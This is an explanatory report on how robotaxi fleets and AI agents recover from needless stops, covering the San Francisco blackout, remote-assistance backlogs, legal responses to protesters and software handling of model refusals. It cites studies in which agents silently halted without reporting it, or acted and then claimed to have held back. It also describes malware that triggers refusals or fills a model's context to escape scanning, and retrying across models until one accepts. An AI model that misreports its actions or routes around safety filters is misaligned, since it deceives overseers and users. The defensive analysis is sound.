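An operator can't use a model's refusal rate in chat to predict what it will do as an agent, including whether it will stop. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports tests with 2,304 prompts in which models refused unsafe requests in chat but often carried them out when they had tools. In the worst case, a model carried out 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. The tests covered unsafe actions, not needless stops.

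Driving models that explain their reasoning can have a similar gap between their explanations and their driving. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers turned a stopped vehicle in a simulated scene from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the model's planned driving distance changed by less than half a metre. Its explanations therefore made the model look far more cautious than it was.

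Liu and colleagues checked both what the agent did and what it told the user. In 17.8% of the runs in which it should have held back, the agent took no action but didn't clearly refuse or ask for clarification. An operator who counts only explicit refusals would miss these silent halts, which are also the hardest to notice in normal use. In another 2.6% of those runs, the agent acted and then claimed to have held back.

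The test should cover the operator's whole system, because the software around a model also affects how readily it stops. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 completed 28.1% of the risky-looking allowed tasks inside the coding agent Codex and 36.6% inside OpenClaw, a program that pushes the model to keep using its tools until the task is done. Safety was about the same in both. Since a short prompt changed Gemini's behaviour so much in Xiao's experiment, operators should also repeat the test whenever they change the agent's instructions.

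Showing that needless stops are rare also takes more tests than most of these researchers ran. Xiao's figure of 9.8%, based on 51 pairs, is compatible with a true rate from 4% to 21%. Even an agent that got through 51 false warnings without a needless stop could have a true rate of almost 6%. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%, an operator would need about 300 varied tests in a row without a needless stop, and a similar number with real dangers to be equally sure that the agent still stops for those.

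## Getting stopped vehicles moving again

Even a well-tested fleet will have some needless stops, and how much disruption each one causes depends largely on how soon the car moves again. The car's software first searches for another plan, then sends a request for advice to remote staff. If that fails, someone has to come and move the car. When many cars are stuck, the operator can also close an area to its fleet or suspend the service.

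### Replanning

A stopped car takes the least effort to recover when it can change lanes, wait for a gap or take another street without anyone's help. Waymo's cars keep working on the problem after requesting advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published letters in which seven companies answered questions about their remote staff. Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone replies.

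Motional, another robotaxi developer, gave the senator some evidence that better planning can replace remote help. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, which would presumably include a stray cone. Since the company improved how its vehicles change lanes and otherwise get around obstacles, that share has fallen to about 6%. The improvement is probably real, because if the number of obstacle requests had stayed the same, all other requests would have had to grow about 140-fold.

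Replanning fails when the rule that stopped the car also rules out every alternative, as in the stop-sign deadlock in Apollo. The car stands still or repeats a manoeuvre although the way is clear. It may not detect that it is stuck, so it may never request help. An operator therefore needs a separate alarm for any car that has stood in a traffic lane for more than, say, two minutes.

### Remote assistance

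When a Waymo sends a request for help, software assigns it to an available staff member with the right training, and the car then follows or rejects that person's advice. Waymo told the senator that getting advice takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Remote assistance works well when the car has misjudged something a person can recognise at a glance, such as an empty bag or a cone that doesn't mark a closure.

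Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one person for every 43 cars, although cars that are charging or parked rarely need advice. About half the staff are in the Philippines. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the US staff include a team that deals with collisions and the police and coordinates towing.

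Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether 70 is enough, because that depends on how often the cars need help. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies refused to disclose that frequency.

The companies also give their staff different powers. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort, so that it doesn't have to wait for a Tesla employee or the emergency services. Waymo's staff can't drive its cars. They have a tool that prompts a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 Waymo had used it only in training.

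Remote assistance can fail for several reasons, and an operator should be able to distinguish them in its logs. If the connection drops, no request arrives. The car may also reject everything the staff suggest, a possibility that Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, thinks the industry has neglected. If the staff are overloaded, requests arrive but wait, and this is the only one of these failures that more staff would solve.

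Wrong advice is harder to notice because the car moves. A federal investigation cited in the senator's report found that a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from remote staff. Rewarding staff only for speed could lead to more such mistakes.

The report also criticises differences in latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and staff. Waymo's median is 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. These differences would matter a lot for remote driving, but a stopped car loses far more time if its request waits ten minutes in a queue.

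### Sending someone to the car

Some stopped cars need help in person, for instance because a cone is blocking a sensor. Motional sends nearby field staff when remote advice fails, and Waymo uses roadside crews and tow trucks. A crew on site can solve almost any problem, but it has to get through traffic that the stopped car may have made worse.

When the crew is slow, police and firefighters have to move the car. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of San Francisco's fire department, said that firefighters can ask Waymo to move a car remotely. But they can't always get through by phone, and sometimes the remote staff can't move the car, so the firefighters do it themselves, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). An operator may not see this failure in its own records unless it logs who moved each car. It is easier to see in the city's emergency calls, like the one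 from the driver stuck behind two Waymos at a traffic light.

### Closing an area or suspending service

If cars get stuck faster than staff can free them, the operator has to reduce the number of cars that need help. It can close a few streets to its fleet or stop taking passengers. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told the senator that it monitors its remote staff's workload and, when it is high, adds staff, moves work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available.

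Suspending service doesn't free cars that are already stuck, and it takes service away from everyone else, as Waymo's overnight closure did after the 50-car prank. It also fails if the operator orders it too late or if cars get stuck on their way out. In either case, the number of stopped cars keeps rising after the order, so the operator should track it continuously.

### The San Francisco blackout

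On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, which tested all of these steps without any attacker. The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no power, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

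Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a confirmation request before crossing. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the cars waited in already congested streets. One resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment.

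City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. KQED and the county's transportation authority describe this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which can't be right if Waymo had only about 1,000 in the city. Many cars must have stopped more than once. A car that waited three minutes and then crossed could count in both the 1,600 stoppages and the 7,000 successful crossings, so the 1,600 can't be read as failed crossings.

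Between them, at least three Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the transportation authority's summary of a public hearing in March 2026. One of the city's emergency dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, the city's means of reporting that remote assistance wasn't working. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had delayed both its answers on the hotline and its advice to the cars.

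San Francisco's mayor called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the roads. Waymo suspended service on Saturday evening, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon. Waymo told KQED that it knew of 62 cases in which its own crews or tow trucks had retrieved a car, and that first responders had moved cars in two cases.

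Waymo attributed the delays to a backlog of requests to its staff. This is more likely than some experts' initial suspicion that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and the staff, because requests had to get through to form a backlog. Patchy coverage could still have made the delays worse.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't handle so many cars needing help at once, and argued that it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. His criticism of the timing seems fair, since the outage peaked in mid-afternoon and Waymo suspended service in the evening. But software and operations are hard to separate here, because the software generated the requests under a rule that Waymo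 had introduced during its early deployment and had not yet adapted to a much larger fleet.

In Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*, William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance and argued that empowering the vehicles could have resolved the jams.

Waymo's main fix was a software change that gives its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. Waymo also revised its emergency procedures, gave its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. But at the hearing, it declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity.

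Information about power cuts won't help much in other kinds of emergency. Koopman's main worry is an earthquake, which could damage roads as well as signals and leave the cars with much more uncertainty to resolve.

### How a backlog grows

Remote assistance can quickly go from working well to failing when requests exceed what staff can handle. Suppose, using invented numbers rather than Waymo's, that 40 staff each handle one request a minute. At 20 requests a minute, half their capacity is unused. If a blackout raises the rate to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 600 after half an hour. A car that requests help then waits 15 minutes while staff answer the 600 requests ahead of it.

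If the operator had halved the requests or doubled the staff beforehand, no backlog would have formed. The table shows what happens if the operator waits half an hour before doing either.

| Change after half an hour | Requests per minute | Answers per minute | Wait for the next car to ask | Time until the backlog is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | 40 | 15 minutes, and rising | Never |
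| Half the requests | 30 | 40 | 15 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Twice the staff | 60 | 80 | 7.5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Both | 30 | 80 | 7.5 minutes | 12 minutes |
| No new requests | 0 | 40 | None ask | 15 minutes |

Doubling the staff helps sooner, but only if the operator can find 40 trained people at a few minutes' notice. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, wants the government to make sure companies have backup remote operations for such events, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Halving the requests is cheaper in the long run, although the benefit shrinks as the fleet grows. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the blackout, and its freeway recall in November 2026 covered 4,488. If each car now sent half as many requests, the total would be only about a tenth lower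 than during the blackout.

The last row approximates a suspension of service, though cars pulling over may still need advice. After ten minutes the backlog is only 200 requests, which the staff could clear in five minutes if no more arrived. This supports Koopman's view that Waymo should have stopped earlier.

A real backlog wouldn't grow at the same rate forever, because a waiting car doesn't keep sending new requests. But in a city with 1,000 robotaxis, 600 waiting requests would mean most of the fleet was already stuck.

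### Cars that block one another

Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others in the blackout. Staff might then have to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent. Smith also suspects that companies manage their queues badly, which could cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone.

Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that a quarter of the answers go to cars that can't move because another robotaxi is in front of them, and these cars have to ask again later. The 40 staff then free only 30 cars a minute. If 35 new requests arrive each minute, which the staff could otherwise handle, the backlog grows by five a minute. Staff would waste fewer answers if they dealt with the car at the front of each jam first. A car blocking an ambulance should come before all of these, however recently it asked.

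Where a car waits also matters. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, told the senator that a truck whose request gets no answer would perform a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo wrote that its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. Yet many waited in traffic lanes during the blackout, perhaps because a slow answer doesn't count as lost contact. An operator could set a time limit after which the car treats a slow answer as lost contact and moves aside if it can.

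Smith argues that if a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, it arguably belongs at Level 3, which requires a person to be ready to take over. That classification would be a poor fit for a taxi with no driver.

### Duties towards emergency services

California has had specific rules on this since 1 July 2026, which apply to Level 4 and 5 vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds when fully loaded. Under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must certify that:

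- remote staff who know the vehicle's situation answer a dedicated emergency phone line within 30 seconds, at any hour when the vehicle is on a public road
- emergency workers beside the vehicle can reach such staff within 30 seconds through a two-way voice device
- the staff can immobilise the vehicle, let an emergency worker move it, or make it move as the worker directs
- the company orders its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's electronic request.

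If a vehicle has an override system, police and firefighters must be able to use it, and the company must train them. The company's plan for first responders must also explain how to remove the vehicle from the road, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

The 30-second rule addresses the 53 minutes on hold. But these deadlines cover answering the phone and sending an order, not clearing the street. A company could answer in 20 seconds and still leave a car in front of a fire station for half an hour, and an order to leave an area doesn't help if the car can't move. An assessor should ask how long the company took to answer and to clear the car on its busiest day, because nearly any company can meet a 30-second limit on a quiet day.

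Koopman and Cummings would go further than California's rules and make fleets above a certain size meet extra permit conditions to show that they can handle large-scale failures. Koopman has also suggested mock disaster drills with city officials present. A drill would probably reveal more than a written plan, because Waymo already had an emergency hotline in December 2025, and only a real surge showed how it would perform.

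There are no federal standards for remote assistance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced plans for a bill that would set standards for remote staff's location, qualifications and latency, and would require companies to report more. The reporting requirement would probably be the most useful part for stopped cars.

### What an assessor should measure

An assessor should ask for the number of needless stops per million miles, the median and worst times to clear a stopped car, and the share of stops that the operator cleared without sending anyone. Each of these figures can mislead, as the blackout shows.

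Someone has to review the recordings to separate needless stops from justified ones. The stop rate also depends on the period it covers. At Waymo's 4 million miles a week, 1,600 stops in one blackout come to 400 per million miles over a week but fewer than eight over a year, so an operator that reports only a national annual average could hide a disastrous day in one city. Some of the stopped cars were probably just stuck in traffic, so the number of needless stops would be lower.

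The time to clear should run from the moment the car stops until it is out of the way, including the wait before someone opens its request. The median describes an ordinary stop, while the worst time shows how long an ambulance could be blocked. If 99 cars get going in two minutes and one takes 40, the median is still two minutes. California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilization Reporting Template* records the minutes until a person at the scene or a remote driver drove the car. This measure suits cars that needed a driver better than cars that got moving with advice alone.

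The blackout looks like a success on the third measure. Crews, tow trucks and first responders moved a car in 64 of nearly 1,600 long stops, so about 96% ended without a visit. The assessor should therefore ask separately how often police or firefighters had to move a car, which California's form also records. An operator can also raise this share by waiting longer before it sends anyone, so a high share means little if the times to clear are long.

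## Keeping an AI agent working after a refusal

Suppose a café owner asks an AI agent to compare ten espresso machines and order the best one for up to $8,000. The agent reads six product pages, but when it adds the seventh, the model provider's safety filter blocks the request. A warning about descaling chemicals may have triggered the filter by mistake, or someone may have posted something alarming in the reviews. Either way, the agent should still be able to compare the other nine machines and tell the owner which page it couldn't read.

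To keep an agent working after a refusal, the operator's software has to recognise the refusal, set aside the page that caused it and restart without it. The software then has to find another way to read the page or ask a person, and keep a record of what happened.

### Recognising a refusal

An operator that monitors an agent by counting failed requests will miss refusals from Claude's filter. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, these refusals arrive with code 200, the web's standard code for success, and only a field giving the reason for stopping identifies them. Refused requests in a batch also come back labelled "succeeded".

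OpenAI reports many of its blocks as errors instead. Its *Cancel a response* lists separate codes for a block under its biology policy, a server fault and a rate limit. An incomplete answer can include a note showing whether the content filter or the length limit ended it. An operator that uses both companies' models must therefore check for both kinds of signal.

Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* and the company's related guides describe several other endings that a program could confuse with a refusal.

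| What the program receives from Claude | What happened | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Refusal" as the reason for stopping | The safety filter cut off the reply | Set aside the cause before trying again |
| A normal ending with no text | The model treated its turn as finished | Ask it to continue in a new message |
| A reply that ends at the length limit | The model ran out of room | Raise the limit or ask for the rest |
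| A pause during a web search | The search reached its limit, ten rounds by default | Send the reply back unchanged |
| A server error or dropped connection | Something broke | Wait and retry |
| No reason for stopping | Usually, no reply arrived | Look for an earlier error |
| A normal ending with text that declines the task | The model itself refused | Check whether the task is complete |

The last case is the hardest to detect, because no code distinguishes a polite refusal from an answer. The operator has to check the contents of the result, for example by requiring a price and a boiler size for every machine. This check would also detect the silent halts that Liu and colleagues found, in which an agent does nothing and doesn't report it.

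Retrying is the right response to a crash. Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, retries temporary faults up to ten times, with growing pauses. If something the model wrote triggered the filter, one more attempt may also work, because the model may word its reply differently. But if the page triggered the filter, it will usually do so again.

An operator can also lose access to a model if its agent retries blindly. OpenAI warns organisations whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach its high-risk thresholds, and cuts them off if the requests continue, usually after seven days. An agent that reread the same page every ten minutes would send about 1,000 requests in that time. If operators send an anonymous identifier for each user, OpenAI can block one user instead of the whole organisation. That would still block the café owner, who did nothing wrong, and OpenAI can't currently unblock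 an individual identifier.

### Setting the cause aside

The seventh page is the likely cause here, because the first refusal came when the agent added it. In other cases the page is not the cause. Anthropic's refusals can include a policy category, and one category covers requests for the model to write out its internal reasoning. When a refusal falls in that category, the cause is usually the operator's own instructions, such as a tool description with a field for the model's private notes. The operator then has to change the instructions, because removing pages won't help.

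Sometimes the cause of a refusal isn't apparent. The OpenAI developer forum post *Responses API with Deep Research with MCP Tool* describes a research agent whose runs ended with a content-filter notice, although the files it read contained nothing that seemed likely to trigger one. An operator could find one bad page among ten in at most four tests by testing half of the remaining pages at a time, but each test that includes the bad page produces another refusal. It's better to have the agent read each page in a separate request from the start, so that a refusal immediately identifies the page. This costs more because the agent has to send its instructions ten times.

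The software should keep the page's address and a copy where the agent won't read them, because the page may contain a true warning. For example, if the manufacturer has recalled the seventh machine because its boiler can burst, an agent that discards the page could order a dangerous machine. The agent should leave that machine out of the order until it has checked an independent source, such as a regulator's recall list, as in Xiao's verify-before-abstain. It can still compare the other nine, although the owner may miss the best offer.

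### Restarting without losing work

Anthropic also allows the operator to clear the whole conversation history instead of removing only the seventh page. This is safer when the cause of the refusal is uncertain, but it deletes what the agent learned from the first six pages. An agent that saves short notes outside the conversation after each page loses at most one page of work. But if the notes quote the text that caused the refusal, they will cause it again, as TomWikiAssist's stored context did.

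The notes shouldn't include anything from the interrupted reply either, because a price that breaks off after "$7" could be $700 or $7,000.

After a restart, an agent can also repeat something it has already done. If a connection fails after Claude has completed a tool call, Claude Code doesn't resend the request, because that could run the same call twice. A shopping agent that repeated a call could buy a second espresso machine. The operator should keep a log of completed actions outside the conversation and have the agent check it before placing an order.

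### Another model, another source or a person

The easiest alternative is to send the request to another model. Anthropic's system can automatically resend a refused request to a model it recommends for that category of refusal, or to up to three models that the operator names. This would probably be enough for a harmless page about descaling. However, some categories have no recommended fallback, and the setting doesn't apply to model calls that the agent's tools make.

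The substitute may be less capable, and small models were the most likely to follow injected text in the tests by Khodayari and colleagues. It would therefore be sensible to let the substitute read the page and return a few facts, but not buy anything. If the substitute is too busy, the original refusal stands, so many refusals at once could overload the fallback when the operator needs it most.

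An operator shouldn't send a refused request to one model after another until one accepts it, since that amounts to switching off the filter. Similarly, Claude Code doesn't try a fallback model when an organisation's own policy check denies a request, because the objection is to the request and would remain with any model.

The agent could also send less of the page. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* recommends a narrower request with only the necessary context, but warns that rewording a forbidden request doesn't make it acceptable. For the espresso machine, the specifications would be enough, without the customer reviews. Frichette suggests using saved content or a fixed rule instead of the model. For example, a simple program could copy the price from the shop's product data.

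If none of this works, the agent can ask the owner to look at the page. That is reasonable for one page in ten, but an operator that sends every doubtful step to a person creates a queue, as Waymo's cars did in the blackout. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, calls human review of every command a bottleneck when an agent's sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

People also review requests badly when they have to do it constantly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each session included one request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after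 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, and the testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. But users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans may give people more to disagree with, but the difference still suggests that the agent should finish the comparison and ask the owner one question about the missing page, rather than interrupt at every step.

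### When a safety check gives no answer

A guardrail checks the purchase before the agent places the order. If the guardrail crashes, whether the order can go ahead depends on whether the operator chose to fail open or closed, and the names of the settings can be misleading. In OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its guardrail software, the default "fail-safe" mode lets work continue when a check can't run, which most security engineers would call fail-open. A stricter "fail-secure" mode raises an error instead. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* tells developers to fail closed when review is unavailable.

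The threshold rule shows why one setting doesn't suit every action. Suppose one unchecked action in a thousand would be harmful and a needless stop costs $5. The table gives the average cost of letting each action through.

| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Average cost of failing open | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the machine in the basket | $1 to undo | $0.001 | Fail open |
| Order it with a right of return | $50 return fee | $0.05 | Fail open |
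| Order it with no refund | $8,000 | $8 | Fail closed |

The two orders are for the same machine at the same price, and only the right of return changes the decision. An operator could therefore reduce needless stops by making more actions reversible, for instance by having the agent buy only from shops that accept returns.

Claude Code also varies its response with the stakes. According to Anthropic, it lets Claude read files and edit most files in its working folder without the automatic check, but denies riskier actions if the check gives no verdict. If the final check is unavailable after a helper agent finishes, Claude still receives the helper's report, with a note to verify the work first.

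Earlier content in a conversation can also make a safety filter refuse the check's own request. Claude Code then denies the action, but tells Claude that the denial isn't a judgement about the action and that it should continue with other tasks. This approach would suit the shopping agent, which can hold back the order and still deliver the comparison. Claude Code normally starts asking the user for approval after the check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total, but these denials don't count toward either limit. If no person is available, it skips the blocked action and keeps working. The final report should list the skipped actions, or the owner may assume that the machine is on its way.

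A time limit on slow checks forces the same choice, as Zhou and colleagues found when web content delayed a guardrail's verdict.

### Missing verdicts in security work

The table assumes that the check failed for an unrelated reason, such as a server fault, so that the failure doesn't change the chance of harm. That assumption is unsafe in malware scanning, because an attacker benefits when a malicious file gets no verdict and may have caused the failure.

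Suppose a scanner uses a model to check 10,000 software packages, ten of which are malicious. The model refuses to check five of the malicious packages because of text they contain, and it also refuses to check 20 harmless ones. One in five of the 25 unchecked packages is malicious, compared with about one in 2,000 of the rest. A refusal is therefore evidence that a package is malicious, and a scanner that ignored refusals would let through half of the malware.

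These numbers support ESET's advice to follow up on missing output and not to rely on a single model. Only 25 packages in 10,000 would need a further check by another provider's model or an older detection method, a small burden compared with missing five malicious packages.

The same rule should apply to incomplete scans. ESET mentions a package whose main file repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's memory before it reached the malicious code. Batch scans need particular care, because a program that counts every "succeeded" result as a clean file would approve the files that Claude refused to analyse.

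### Recording refusals and looking for clusters

For each refusal, the operator should record the page, task, model, category, time and the agent's next action. Anthropic recommends logging one event for every refusal and another for every reply from a fallback model, and raising an alarm if the counts differ. If 200 refusals lead to 190 fallback replies, ten requests went unanswered.

However, the totals can match even when requests have gone unanswered. After one refusal, Anthropic's system can send the rest of the conversation directly to the fallback model for about an hour. Those later replies count as fallback replies, even though they don't follow new refusals. Ten such replies would bring the total to 200 and hide the ten unanswered requests. It's safer to match each refusal with its own reply.

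Daily totals can also hide a single bad page. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 pages a day and normally has two refusals per 1,000. It should then have about 20 refusals a day, with ordinary variation between 11 and 29. If five different tasks fail on the same page, the total rises only to about 25, which is within that range. But five refusals in five attempts at one page would almost never happen by chance, so the operator should group refusals by page and by website as well as by day.

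A cluster of refusals on one page suggests that the page is the cause. If refusals rise across unrelated websites on the same day, the operator should first check for changes to its own instructions, the model or the provider's filter. The policy category of a refusal may help to separate false alarms from real ones. Anthropic charges for biology refusals even if the model has produced no output, because it measures few false alarms in that category, but it doesn't charge for cybersecurity refusals with no output. This suggests that cybersecurity refusals are more often mistaken.

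When a provider's filter repeatedly blocks harmless work, the operator can report it. OpenAI asks for the exact message, the model, the time and, if available, the request ID. The operator will have these details only if its software saved them when the refusal occurred.

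## Responding to the people who stop agents

A fine might discourage a rival who traps robotaxis, but it wouldn't solve the problem of a resident who traps them because their reversing alarms keep him awake. Someone who writes a malicious file may live where no court will fine them. Once an agent is working again, its operator therefore needs to find out who stopped it and why.

### Why people object to robotaxis, and who relies on them

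Safe Street Rebel, which stopped robotaxis in San Francisco in 2023 by putting traffic cones on them, objected to companies using the city as a testing ground. In KQED's report, Manissa Maharawal, an American University professor who has studied such protests, says that tech products keep arriving there "with very little input from anyone who lives here". The protesters could also argue that a cone leaves nothing to repair, unlike a slashed tyre. Axios' *Waymo set for Denver launch in 2026* (2025) reports that a 2017 Colorado law prevents cities and counties from making their own rules for driverless vehicles, so Denver's city government can do little about similar objections.

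Professional drivers are worried about their jobs. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) reports that their unions have helped to defeat robotaxi bills in many states. Bill Davis, who leads a Teamsters local, opposed a bill in Washington, D.C., because it would come "at the expense of middle-class professional drivers". If the man trapping Waymos in Denver drives for Lyft, as Tangermann guesses, he is also taking a competitor's cars off the road, which is harder to defend than a protest.

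The residents beside Waymo's charging lots in Santa Monica mostly want to sleep. In court papers quoted in FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo Santa Monica charging lots banned from overnight operations*, they compare their homes to "mini-Las Vegas" and to "living next door to a spaceship". The city says its lawsuit isn't about whether driverless cars belong there. Waymo could therefore satisfy these residents without giving up any rides, which wouldn't be possible with a group that wants its cars gone.

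Some of the strongest criticism of robotaxis comes from people who have never used a cone to stop one. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of San Francisco's emergency management department, said at the March 2026 hearing on the blackout that police and firefighters were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for robotaxis, according to Fortune (2026). She called this untenable.

Operators reply that they have permission to run their cars and that the cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo's data show 84% fewer crashes involving cyclists, according to Denver7. But a 15-year-old skateboarder told the station that he can't really hear the electric cars coming, and people in Santa Monica complain that Waymo's cars beep all night.

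Passengers have reasons to want the service. Bucket List Community News describes Tess Olmstead, who needed a ride in San Francisco at 2 a.m., found it unsettling to be a woman alone in an Uber, and took a Waymo instead. Activists who check that a car is empty before they cone it can't see who has just ordered it. Their case is weakest on obstruction, because they also can't know whether an ambulance will need the lane, and coning can cause the same obstruction they complain about.

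How much sympathy a protest deserves also depends on whether people had another way to object. San Francisco's activists could speak at a public meeting before the vote on robotaxis, although the vote went against them. Santa Monica's residents persuaded their city to sue. Blocking a street is unsafe either way, but an operator that has ignored complaints for months has a weak case for calling the result mere vandalism.

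### What the law offers when nothing is damaged

In November 2026, a spokesman for Denver's district attorney told the Denver Post why the office wasn't charging the man who used the cones and eggs: "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed." According to Slashdot's summary, prosecutors considered it a civil matter. But the spokesman also told Denverite, a local news site, that the office was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the City Attorney to find "the most appropriate legal mechanism to make this behavior stop".

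According to Stumpf, Waymo disagrees that there was no damage, because it had to take cars out of service and pay for cleaning. But its public position on enforcement is mild. A spokesman said the company would support whatever steps police thought appropriate.

The statements quoted from the district attorney's office don't address Colorado offences that require no damage. At least three such offences could be relevant, set out in FindLaw's *Colorado Revised Statutes Title 18. Criminal Code § 18-9-107*, Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 18-9-114* and FindLaw's *Colorado Revised Statutes Title 18. Criminal Code § 18-9-116*.

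| Conduct | Level of offence | Difficulty in the Denver case |
|---|---|---|
| Making a street impassable, or passage unreasonably inconvenient or hazardous | Petty offence | One trapped taxi may leave room for other traffic |
| Forcibly stopping and hindering a vehicle that provides public transport | Petty offence | Placing a cone may not count as force |
| Throwing any object or substance at a vehicle | Civil infraction | Covers the eggs but not the cones |

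The law on obstructing streets covers reckless as well as deliberate obstruction, according to Counsel Stack's *Colorado Statutes § 18-9-107*, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove the man meant to hold up other drivers. The law on hindering transport seems the closest match, particularly since the man first blocked each car with his Toyota. A court might still decide that "forcibly" requires more than parking in front of a car and putting out cones. The rule about thrown objects clearly covers eggs, but only as a civil infraction, the least serious of these categories.

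Trapping a passenger in a car against their will is far more serious than delaying an empty taxi. An operator that wants the police to act should therefore report whether each car had a passenger, along with how long it was stuck, whether other traffic could pass and what fares it lost. If the operator reports only the cost of cleaning, the police may answer that nothing was damaged.

Prosecutors have an easier case when tampering causes damage. The man accused of putting a cone on a Waymo in San Francisco in July 2025 faced four charges, all of which depended on damage. According to the San Francisco District Attorney, three were for vandalism causing more than $400 of damage, and the fourth was for causing less damage as someone with earlier vandalism convictions. The office also asked the court to keep him in custody until trial as a risk to public safety.

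Operators can also go to civil court, but The Independent reports that Waymo failed to get a restraining order against the Santa Monica resident who had repeatedly blocked its cars. That doesn't make blocking the cars lawful, since a court can refuse an emergency order for many reasons. To sue in Denver, Waymo would first have to identify the man, and even then it might spend far more on lawyers than the roughly $2,000 it paid for cleaning.

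Recent legislation in California puts the burden on operators rather than on the people who obstruct their cars. In 2026 the legislature sent the governor SB 1246, which would set standards for remote operations and for communication with first responders, including when a driverless car blocks traffic, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the senator's office. A California State Assembly analysis describes civil penalties of up to $5,000 or $10,000 per violation, which city attorneys and county counsel could pursue. Under such a law, a company could owe thousands of dollars for responding badly to a stop that somebody else caused. This seems harsh but is defensible, because the company controls how quickly it responds, and a stopped car can delay an ambulance regardless of who put out the cone.

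Doerfler (2026), in *Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars*, reports that the lawmakers are also considering operators' duties, including how to ticket driverless cars and what help disabled riders may need to board them.

### When a website owner turns agents away

Website owners who turn AI agents away have a better claim than a protester with a cone on a public street, because the site belongs to them. Kyle Kingsbury, who blogs as Aphyr, wanted to keep Claude off the blog because of "so much LLM spam", meaning unwanted text written by language models. Other owners don't want AI companies to use their writing without permission, or see no reason to serve pages to software that will never buy anything.

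People who use agents can reply that they are only asking software to read a page they could open themselves. Someone with poor eyesight may depend on that help. Site owners therefore have good reason to allow such visits, but they aren't obliged to, just as a shop can refuse to deal with a customer's assistant even if it would welcome the customer.

Site owners usually state their wishes in robots.txt, a plain text file listing the parts of a site that automated visitors should avoid. Its rules can apply to all automated visitors or only to named ones. The file doesn't block anything and works only if each program fetches and follows it. Under RFC 9309 (2022), the internet standard that defines the format, the rules are not a form of access authorization. Khodayari and colleagues note that web agents based on language models don't consistently follow them.

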